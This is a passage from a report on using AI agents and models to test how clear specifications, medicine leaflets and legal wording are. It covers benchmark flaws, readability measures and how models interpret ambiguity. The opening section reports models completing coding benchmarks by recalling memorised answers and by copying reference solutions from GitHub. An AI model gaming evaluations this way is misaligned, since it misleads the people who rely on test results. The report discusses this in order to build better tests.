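An agent may also complete a task because its training data included the answer. One SWE-bench task requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that this parameter had appeared in a later version. A person with only the issue would have no reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

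The problem is widespread in public benchmarks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leaked data, and for more than 18% the model could recall part of the actual solution or its tests. Recalling the solution or tests is more worrying for a test of clarity, because a model that remembers only which file to edit still has to work out what to change.

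The text itself can also contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which 32.67% of successful solutions to SWE-bench tasks had the answer in the issue or its comments. An agent with internet access may instead look up the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

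Comparing each successful solution with the reference can reveal memorised solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for two kinds of coding task and didn't find the cluster of near-identical solutions that copying would produce. This is stronger evidence against word-for-word copying than against a remembered detail such as "edit_only".

An agent is much less likely to rely on memory of a specification that is new and unpublished. With a public one, the tester can change an arbitrary detail, such as the name of an output column, in both the text and the tests. An agent that relies on memory will tend to produce the old name.

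### When the tests reject a valid reading

The issues in SWE-bench were written for developers who knew the projects, and some left out information that an outsider would need. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks for underspecified issues and for tests that would reject a correct solution. Three engineers rated each task. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became a standard measure of coding agents.

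In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that this set was no longer useful either. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the issue. The share for all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the audit covered tasks that models often failed, but the faulty tasks it found still make up about 16% of the full set.

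In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue. Many working solutions failed because they didn't use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One issue reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from an edit that had fixed three.

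On tasks like these, an agent can follow the text and still fail, or pass because it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found signs of this, since models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it. It has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some of the ambiguous rewrites discussed earlier have the same weakness. One original exercise asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and a rewritten version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the correct answer to the rewritten version is 180, but the tests still require 15. Yang and colleagues count this as vagueness, but the rewritten sentence has an obvious meaning, and a model that reads it correctly will fail the tests.

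The audit also shows the limits of asking people to rate a specification. Three engineers had reviewed each of these tasks, but many faults remained. A reviewer who can see the solution may not notice that the text leaves part of it out.

Dan and colleagues used a stronger check when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. They gave revised instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and kept a revision only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. They repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, 141 of them because the tests required something the instructions didn't state. In one of these, the instructions said to use a folder's name, and two agents reported "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample" because the reference solution dropped the ending. The researchers added that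 rule to the instructions.

This comes close to a usability test of a specification. It also takes a lot of work: the project's 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks. One engineer's success can mislead just as an agent's can, because either may correctly guess a detail missing from the specification. But the engineer is a person working from the text, and is much less likely than a model to have memorised the original solution.

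Failed agent runs help find faulty specifications, but they don't find most of them. In the same project, examining the failed runs of four agent set-ups flagged 54 tasks. A language model and then a person also compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution, which flagged 161 tasks. Only 15 tasks were on both lists. Engineers later rejected some of the flags, but a tester who looks only at failed runs would still miss many possible faults.

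After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 completed all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). A success rate this high leaves little room to measure improvements, but removing a requirement can still lower it, so the fixed-task design remains useful for finding which sentences the agent depends on.

### When the intended reader is an agent

People now write some text mainly for agents. A tool description covers what a piece of software does, when to use it and what information to give it. An instruction file in a codebase might cover how to run the tests and which folders a coding agent should leave alone. The agent's success with such text is the result the writer wants, rather than a proxy for human success.

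The fixed-task design works well for this kind of text. Suppose an agent has one tool for finding orders and another for finding customers, and often picks the wrong one. The writer can change one description, give the agent the same requests, and count how often it picks correctly. The requests should include some for which the tool is the wrong choice, because otherwise a description that only makes the agent use the tool more often could look like an improvement. The writer should also keep some requests back to check the final wording.

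However, success with one agent may not carry over to another. Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, asked coding agents to build a program that converts database scripts from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL's. Each agent wrote its own specification first. The researchers then gave some agents a specification that another had written, and measured what share of 1,802 converted scripts were valid SQL, the language of these databases:

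| Agent building the program | Its own specification | Kiro's specification | Gemini's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Kiro | 33.7% | – | 43.5% |
| Google Gemini | 45.5% | 0%, then 2.3% on a repeat | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.5% | 43.4% | 63.0% |

The researchers summarise each transfer by dividing an agent's result with the other agent's specification by its result with its own. A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost. Gemini's ratio with Kiro's specification was only 0.05 on the repeat (2.33/45.54), while Copilot's was almost exactly 1. Testing Kiro's specification only on Copilot would therefore have given no warning that it would fail with Gemini. Copilot did better with Gemini's specification than with its own, with a ratio of 1.45.

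The form of the specification seems to have caused much of the trouble. When Gemini rewrote Kiro's specification in its own preferred form before converting the scripts, 43.6% of the converted scripts were valid. But they were still much less similar in structure to the correct scripts than those Gemini produced from its own specification (0.22 compared with 0.69, where 1 is identical). Rewriting doesn't help every agent, since Copilot's share of valid scripts fell to 14.1% when it rewrote the same specification. Length doesn't explain the results, because Kiro did better with Gemini's specification of about 190 lines than with its own of about 1,600.

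The 1,802 scripts make these results look more precise than they are. Each agent built a conversion program, and one bug could spoil most of its output, so each percentage in the table reflects roughly one attempt. Tuning alone raised Copilot's result with its own specification from 43.5% to 73.0%, a bigger change than most of the differences between specifications. Gemini's failure with Kiro's specification is more convincing because it was nearly total and happened twice.

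A writer should test a specification several times on every agent that will use it, and test it again when the model changes. People also have to maintain specifications, and an agent's success with a specification doesn't show that a colleague could find and correct an outdated rule in it.

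## Testing whether a text is easy enough for people to understand

Medicine leaflets, tax guidance and safety instructions are written for people, so an agent's success with them is again only a proxy for human understanding. A tester can have a model answer questions about the text, have it rate the text's difficulty, or use a deliberately weak model as the reader, hoping that it will struggle where people do. Knowing how testers measure understanding in people helps in judging these methods.

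### How testers measure understanding in people

In the EU, a company that wants to sell a new medicine usually has to show that patients can use its leaflet. Sherwood's *User test*, a presentation from Sweden's medicines agency, describes a common method. After a pilot with two or three people, an interviewer tests at least two groups of ten, asking each person about 15 questions. At least 90% of participants should find the relevant information, and 90% of those should understand it, which makes 81% overall. With 20 participants, this means in practice that at least 16 have to answer each question correctly, so good results on side effects can't make up for poor ones on the dose.

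For Sherwood, understanding "means acting properly", so the interviewer asks what the participant would do. If a leaflet contains the sentence "Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine", the interviewer might ask, "You're going to a wedding on the third day of treatment. What would you do about the champagne?" Sherwood advises against questions that reuse the leaflet's words or that people can answer with "yes" or "ask my doctor".

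Testers exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and try to include people who find written information difficult. A language model has far more in common with the excluded group.

Testing with 20 people gives only a rough result. If 70% of all patients would answer a question correctly, there is still a 24% chance that at least 16 of a random 20 will, which is enough to pass. If 90% would, the question has a 96% chance of passing, but a leaflet with 15 such questions has only about a 50% chance of passing on all of them, assuming the results are independent. Testers therefore use the early rounds mainly to find sentences to rewrite.

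Another method is to have people carry out the instructions. In *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (2021), 40 consumers planned dosing schedules from labels for fictitious medicines, and 20 did so from revised versions. Some labels gave the number of doses a day, while others gave times such as "morning" or "7 to 9 AM", or the interval between doses. A person can repeat "three times a day" correctly and still plan all three doses between breakfast and lunch. *PlainPairs* (Kraishan, 2026) cites research from 2006 showing that patients often misread even short instructions on medicine containers.

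Reading time can show that a text takes effort to read even when people answer questions about it correctly. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 638 adults as they read news articles in either the original or a version simplified by language teachers. They measured how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. Simplification reduced reading time by an average of 12 milliseconds per word for native English speakers and 32 milliseconds for other readers. Detecting effects this small requires many readers, and about 106 people read each version of a paragraph. Reading time needs to be combined with comprehension questions, because someone can read quickly and misunderstand.

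### How small a real improvement can be

Google researchers tested whether simplifying a text helps people understand it (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*). They used Gemini to simplify 31 passages while keeping as much of the content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original passages, the simplified ones or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each passage. They excluded people with an educational background in a topic from the test on that topic.

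People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same when people couldn't look back at the passage while answering.

The gain varied a lot by topic. It was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The average was 3.9, which implies that biology and literature together showed no gain. The largest gain on a single question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. The original described "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" and impaired gas exchange, while the simplified version said that the lungs could not exchange gases properly.

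The benefit could be larger for people who need the information. Guidroz and colleagues note that their participants had no particular reason to care about the passages and may have rushed to collect their payment. In pilot studies, many people gave written answers too short to be useful, so the main trial used multiple choice.

A tester could not detect an improvement of this size using a model that answers nearly everything correctly. In the log-odds model from the start of this report, going from 44.3% to 48.2% is a 0.16 rise in clarity, which would raise an AI model's accuracy from 99.0% to about 99.14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,600 answers per version from people but about 70,000 from the AI model. Even the figure of 70,000 assumes independent answers, and repeated runs of one model on the same 62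 questions are far from independent.

### Having the model answer the questions

Models can score almost perfectly on reading tests meant for people. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (Jain, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 on about 1,000 questions covering skills such as vocabulary, word recognition and sentence completion. GPT-4o answered 98.8% correctly and o1 answered 99.1%, compared with 87.6% for the 2,142 students in the dataset. When a model misses only about ten questions in 1,000, its results give almost no information about which of the other questions students find hard.

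Test designers estimate difficulty with item response theory, which resembles the log-odds model but also accounts for how sharply each question separates strong readers from weak ones. To use it, they need readers who get some of the questions wrong.

Jain and colleagues also asked the models to estimate each question's difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates agreed moderately well with those based on the students' answers, but they were too close together, and o1's were even closer. However, the prompt included the correct answers and a summary of how students had performed, so the agreement is only weak evidence that a model could rank the questions without human results.

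*Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to questions about four hospital discharge summaries that varied in length and difficulty. Ninety-nine people read three summaries each and answered ten questions per summary. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing patients of different ages and backgrounds.

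The models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. On the factual questions, all four models' answers were closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one. The models were even less accurate at predicting how clear people would find the summaries. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), 30% of people gave a long summary one of the two ratings for greatest difficulty, but the model never did. A hospital that relied on these answers would probably underestimate how many patients need help, especially among those with less education.

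Some of the factual questions in Ma and colleagues' study asked people whether they knew something, such as the names of all their medications, without asking them to state it. People can wrongly believe they know, so agreement between a person and the model on these questions doesn't show that either would follow the instructions correctly. Only six participants were 55 or older, although many hospital patients are.

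Scrambled text shows most plainly that a model can succeed with something that isn't clear to people. *Take one tablet before breakfast* might become *Ekat noe battle ebrofe aktsarefb*. A patient could work this out as a puzzle, but it isn't a clear instruction. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 restored sentences even when every word was scrambled, reducing the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to recover the original) by 95%. It also kept much of its usual accuracy when answering questions about scrambled passages. Most other models at the time had difficulty with text this badly scrambled. The study tested only models, but GPT-4 almost certainly reads such text better than people do.

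Scrambling a text removes none of its information, so this result concerns bad presentation rather than missing facts. It also suggests a simple check for testers, who can scramble a leaflet and ask the model the same questions again. If the model still answers correctly, its success with the original is no evidence that people will find the wording clear. Testers should also ask the questions without the leaflet, because a model may be able to answer questions about a common medicine from its training data.

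### Having the model rate the difficulty

A rating avoids the ceiling effect, since a model that understands a text perfectly can still call it difficult. Writers have long used formulas for this. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word a grade of 8. It doesn't measure whether the sentences make sense, so it gives the scrambled leaflet roughly the same grade as the original. Different formulas can also give the same text different grades. Kraishan found that the median US medication guide was at grade 8.7 by Flesch-Kincaid and grade 11.1 by SMOG, another common formula. The same guides scored about two grades higher when measured from files that had lost their headings and lists.

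Model ratings usually agree with human judgments better than traditional readability formulas do. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 traditional measures and six model-based ones on five collections of English texts. Ratings by Llama 3.3 consistently ranked near the top for agreement with people, probably because people consider more than sentence length. The reasons people gave for their judgments of 90 short explanations included the use of examples and whether schools would teach the topic at that level. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) likewise found that most formulas matched people's judgments of plain-language summaries poorly, while the best model reached a correlation of 0.56.

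However, the advantage depends on the texts. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, compared five newer models with formulas on four collections. The table gives rank correlations with the level that people had assigned to each text, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Texts | Best model set-up | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| News rewritten for US school grades | 0.79 | 0.95 |
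| News rewritten for learners of English | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| English texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovene schoolbooks | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Average sentence length was the best "formula" on all three English collections. It beat the model on both sets of rewritten news, where the same article appears at several levels. Comparing those versions resembles a writer's choice between two drafts, but the result doesn't mean that writers should rely on sentence length. The people who rewrote the articles shortened the sentences on purpose, so the measure partly detects their method. A writer could get the same score by splitting sentences without making the text clearer.

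In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) tested ten models on 14 text collections. They got the most robust results by combining a model's rating with readability formulas. According to Thieffry and Martinc, Grossman and Chen also found that an earlier way of prompting models beat the best formula on only six of the 14 collections.

Model ratings may also be too coarse or unstable to distinguish between two drafts. In one of Belem and colleagues' collections, over 81% of the scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. When Thieffry and Martinc repeated a run on different hardware, 11% of the ratings changed, and 23% changed when the prompt included an example text for each level. A tester should have the model rate each draft several times before trusting a small difference.

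Most of these studies checked the ratings against assigned levels or people's opinions, which can differ from what people understand. In Guidroz and colleagues' trial, confidence and perceived ease improved on more topics than the number of correct answers did, and the researchers concluded that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues checked ratings against reading behaviour instead. For each pair of original and simplified passages, they compared the change in a model's rating with the change in how easily people read the text. Ratings from six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the changes in reading ease poorly, as did the formulas and two commercial systems. The test was about the size of the improvement, so it doesn't show that the models would rate the harder version as easier. But an editor with 50 rewritten paragraphs couldn't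 rely on the ratings to find the ones that rewriting had helped most.

### Using a weaker model as the reader

In *JRE-L*, Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025) built a system to write popular science articles, using a weaker model as a test reader. They had first asked a model to rate how readable each draft was, but it gave similar ratings to two drafts that mentioned "low-cost paper-based microfluidic diagnostic tests", although only one explained the term properly. A human reader found that draft easier.

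They then had a small model with 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) read the drafts and write notes explaining the key terms. When a draft didn't explain the diagnostic test, the model wrote little more about it than that it was "combined with deep learning". A larger model, acting as editor, looked for gaps in the notes and suggested changes, and a third model revised the article. This is more useful to a writer than a score, because a poor note shows which term needs explaining.

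The experiment doesn't show that the reader has to be weak, though. The finished articles averaged 10.69 on three readability formulas, where lower means easier. Replacing the small reader with one about four times larger barely changed the score (10.73), while removing the reader raised it to 11.26. Most of the benefit seems to have come from taking notes. Formulas are also a poor way to check whether an article explains its terms. Four people with or studying for master's degrees also rated the articles. On topics outside their field, they gave the system's articles 3.65 out of 5 for readability and GPT-4's 3.40, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

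The small model could also fill in a missing explanation from its own knowledge, since its instructions allowed this. A tester who wants to find missing explanations should tell the model to use only the text, although it may not fully comply.

A weak model that answers half of the questions correctly avoids the ceiling effect, but it may get different questions wrong than people do. It might make mistakes on a long list that people follow easily, or correctly answer a question about a technical term that people don't understand. Before relying on such a model, a tester can give it two versions of a text that people have already been tested on, and check whether it scores higher on the same version as people did and misses the same questions.

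### Predicting reading time from surprisal

A model can also supply a measure of difficulty without answering or rating anything. Surprisal is how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word's surprisal is 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. People tend to look longer at words with high surprisal, so a text's average surprisal gives some indication of how much effort it takes to read. In Gruteke Klein and colleagues' study, the original news passages averaged 5.01 bits per word and the simplified ones 4.77.

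In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to a language model, fitted human reading times less well when it came from larger models, even though those models were better at predicting text. They suggested that the larger models had memorised so much text that they predicted words such as names far better than people do.

Small models remain useful for testing readability. Surprisal calculated with Pythia 70M, which has just 70 million parameters, tended to predict the effect of simplification better than any other measure Gruteke Klein and colleagues tried, including ratings by GPT-5. Word length and word frequency also did well, so a tester without access to a model's probabilities could start with those.

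Larger models may still contain the information needed to predict reading times. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally makes its prediction from the last one. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) calculated surprisal at every layer of 12 models and compared it with the eye movements of people reading English as a second language. Inner layers generally predicted reading times better than the last layer, though the improvement on new texts was small. The layers that best predicted how long people spent on a word at first reading tended to be deeper for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones, so no single layer is best for every audience.

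Surprisal can also be misleading as a measure of clarity. Thieffry and Martinc note that texts simplified with a restricted vocabulary can have higher surprisal than academic prose, because they are unlike most of the model's training data. A text with low surprisal can also lack information the reader needs. For example, "Take the tablets as before" uses common, fairly predictable words, but a new patient wouldn't know what "before" refers to.

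## How people and models interpret ambiguous wording

A short, easy-to-read sentence can still have two meanings. In a building game that researchers use to study cooperation, one player (the architect) sees a target structure of coloured blocks, and another (the builder) has to build it from the architect's typed messages. In one session, after the builder had finished a shape on one side, the architect wrote "now the same thing on the other side", which could mean an identical copy or a mirror image.

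A tester could check four things about how readers handle this message: whether they notice that it has two readings, which reading they act on, how the choices divide when many people get the same message, and whether they ask a question before they build. The answer to one doesn't necessarily predict the others. A builder may notice both readings and silently pick one, or ask about the colour of the blocks without noticing that "same" is ambiguous. A success rate records only whether the finished blocks match the target.

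### Who asks

The builder in that session went ahead without asking and then had to redo much of the work. A language model given the same conversation generated a question about whether the architect wanted a mirror image.

The example comes from Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, who compared human builders with models in 100 sessions. Experts had marked 16 places where an expression could refer to more than one thing in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row of red blocks. The researchers counted the questions that addressed these ambiguities:

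| Builder | Questions about the ambiguity |
|---|---|
| People | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of such thinking | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 |

People did ask about other things in the same 100 sessions. They asked 182 clarification questions, mostly about missing details, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 questions to confirm what they had done. To confirm, they often built something first and then typed "like that?", which none of the models did. So people tended to ask when an instruction left out details and to guess when its wording was ambiguous.

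It was often sensible for the builder to guess. When an architect writes "that's perfect", for example, the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to. But in a few cases, as with the mirror image, the builder guessed wrong and lost time.

The comparison makes the models look more alert to ambiguity than they would be in ordinary use. According to their prompt, they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, and the required reply format had a slot for one. Each model set-up generated between 276 and 383 questions in total, yet even Llama 3.3 addressed the ambiguity at only five of the 16 places. Without such a prompt, models may generate fewer questions than people do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models did far less than people to check for shared understanding and carried on as if it already existed.

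A tester can't assume the wording is clear just because a reader, whether an agent or a person, asks no questions. The number of questions an agent asks may also depend more on its prompt than on the text.

### Noticing without saying

Models often recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

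Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. This matters for usability tests, where an agent usually works from a screen or document. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask more often, but a tester still shouldn't rely on an agent to point out unclear wording unprompted. It is better to have the agent do the task in one run and judge the wording in another, so that being asked to judge doesn't affect how it does the task.

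A model's yes-or-no judgment of whether wording is ambiguous isn't much use, because models also flag clear wording. Several of Su and Cardie's models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous when they had no passages to consult. If 10 of the 100 sentences in a manual are ambiguous, a model that flags 70% of those and 50% of the clear ones will flag 7 + 45 = 52 sentences. Only 7 of those 52, or 13%, are ambiguous, which is hardly better than the 10% a tester would get by picking sentences at random.

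Asking a model which of two sentences is more ambiguous may not help either. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired ambiguous Chinese sentences with similar clear ones. When twelve models had to answer immediately, they picked the ambiguous sentence 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting them reason first usually helped, but they still made mistakes. Qwen3-32B once wrote out both meanings of a phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", then dismissed the second as less natural and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

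That answer contained what a tester needs, but the verdict hid it. A more useful prompt asks for every plausible reading and what the reader would do under each. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to answer in this way. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should give one answer in which the budget applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers. Training rewarded two things:

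recall = valid answers given / all valid answers

precision = valid answers given / all answers given

In one study, researchers rewarded a model for recall on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones, so it learned to cover the real alternatives without inventing others. It found more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with.

A tester can use recall and precision to compare an agent's list of readings with the readings people take. Suppose builders take the architect's message to mean either a copy or a mirror image. If the agent lists these two plus "the same shape in another colour", its recall is 2/2 but its precision is 2/3, and the writer wastes time on a reading that no builder takes. An agent that lists only the mirror image has perfect precision but a recall of 1/2, so the ambiguity stays in the text.

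The list may also miss some kinds of ambiguity more than others. In Su and Cardie's study, people often cited unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battlefield. Models cited scope much less often and overused the explanation that two people or things share a name.

### How readers divide between the readings

Suppose 60 of 100 builders would make the mirror image that the architect wants and 40 would make a copy. An agent that always chooses the more common reading succeeds on every run, overstating human success by 40 points. If only 45 builders would make the mirror image, the same agent fails every time and understates human success by 45 points. With two possible readings, the agent is most misleading when people split almost evenly, which is also when the message most needs rewriting.

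Some evidence suggests that models favour the majority reading. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models matched the most common human interpretation of a message's implied meaning more closely than smaller ones did. This agreement, which researchers often count as progress, doesn't show whether a model can also represent the people who read the message differently.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three examiners and 26 models marked answers from a mock Thai bar exam under the official grading rules. The rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the two more generous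 examiners. Three fell in between, and one small model came close to the strict examiner but didn't mark that way consistently.

The result is based on three answers to one question, and the strict reading comes from a single examiner, so it is weak evidence of how common that reading is among lawyers. But it shows that many models from different companies may all miss a reading that a trained person considers correct. Someone who saw only the models' marks would have had little reason to suspect that the rule was incomplete.

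### How training removes alternatives

Part of the narrowing seems to come from how developers train models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and agents normally use models of this second kind. Mo and colleagues had both kinds translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English 50 times each, then grouped the translations by meaning. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat":

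| Model | Cat protects owner, base | Cat protects owner, instruction-trained | Protect the cat, base | Protect the cat, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 0% | 86% | 100% |

The remaining translations had other meanings or were poor. After instruction training, each of the four models gave the same reading all 50 times, but two gave one reading and two gave the other. So fifty identical results from one model don't even show that another model would agree. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ambiguous social situations. GPT, Claude and Gemini each usually settled on one interpretation, and they could confidently contradict one another.

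A base model isn't necessarily a better choice for a tester. Mo and colleagues measured the variety of meanings with entropy, as Kuric and colleagues did for clicks, but didn't scale it to run from 0 to 1. Instruction training reduced Qwen2.5-14B's entropy from 1.55 to 0.36 on ambiguous sentences, but also from 1.30 to 0.29 on clear ones. Ambiguous sentences produced about 20% more entropy than clear ones both before and after training, so most of the base model's variety had nothing to do with ambiguity. Mo and colleagues also didn't measure how people divide between the readings, so the base models' more even splits aren't necessarily closer to people's.

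Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn words for probability, such as "likely", into a number from 0 to 100, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did, but they gave "possible" an average of about 51, while people's average was about 37. The human average is itself misleading, because people tend to take "possible" to mean either close to 0 or close to 50. A warning that an allergic reaction is "possible" will therefore leave some readers thinking that it hardly ever happens, and a writer would not learn this from an agent that reads the word as 51.

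### Ordinary meaning in law

US judges often have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand a contract or a law, which is close to what a tester wants to know about an instruction. In one case, the court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom reported in a 2024 opinion that he had asked language models what "landscaping" meant.

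Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) set out the case for using models to judge what words ordinarily mean in *Prompting from the bench*, before arguing against it. Newsom argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they have learned from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives, such as a judge's choice of dictionary. A study by Eric Martínez, based on real cases, also provides some evidence that models are accurate. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and Martínez concluded that models can track public opinion at least as well as courts do.

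Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 insurance scenarios, which earlier researchers had given to over 1,300 people, collecting about 30 judgments per scenario. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, phrasing the question in nine ways that should all lead a consistent reader to the same conclusion. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no" or asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered. Others used negatives, such as "do you disagree" that the person "is not covered".

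The models reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure understates how consistent the better models were, since GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the double negatives would confuse people too, but there is no human figure for comparison because the people in the earlier study didn't have to answer all nine versions. Still, a lawyer could try several phrasings and show the court only the one that helped their client.

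The comparison with people's answers is more relevant to usability tests. With the phrasing that worked best, GPT-4's answers accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people said "covered" (R² = 0.60). They matched the majority view 83% of the time, using a cut-off that the researchers had chosen from the human answers. Always saying "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. GPT-4's answers were also more extreme than people's. The share of people who said "covered" was only about 52 percentage points higher in scenarios where GPT-4's answer was a certain "yes" than in those where it was a certain "no".

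In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. A company that relied on GPT-4 to check this policy would have misjudged what its customers expected.

The two sides largely agree on the numbers, since Martínez's 78% is close to the 83% here, but they disagree about whether that is good enough. Purushothama and colleagues say that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time without reliable warning. They also question Newsom's reasoning, because a model may be repeating what people say about words, for example in dictionaries, rather than analysing how people use them. Both objections seem right for a court, but a tester who only wants to find doubtful clauses before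 consulting people can tolerate more errors.

Purushothama and colleagues report that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across phrasings when it reasoned first, but still didn't match people's judgments well. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that the earlier models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners in a hard case even when asked the identical question. Improved consistency makes a model easier to use, but it can also make a reading that most people reject look settled.

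In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning, because the question invites a single answer even if people reasonably disagree. They distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear limits. "Landscaping" seems mainly vague, so listing its meanings wouldn't settle whether it covers a trampoline. A tester would do better to give readers borderline examples, such as a trampoline, a pond and a garden shed, and ask which ones count as landscaping. According to Purushothama and colleagues, US Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful approach would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

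### Sentences that mislead at first reading

Garden-path sentences have only one correct reading but lead people towards another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many readers first think the man was hunting the deer, then have to revise that when they reach "ran".

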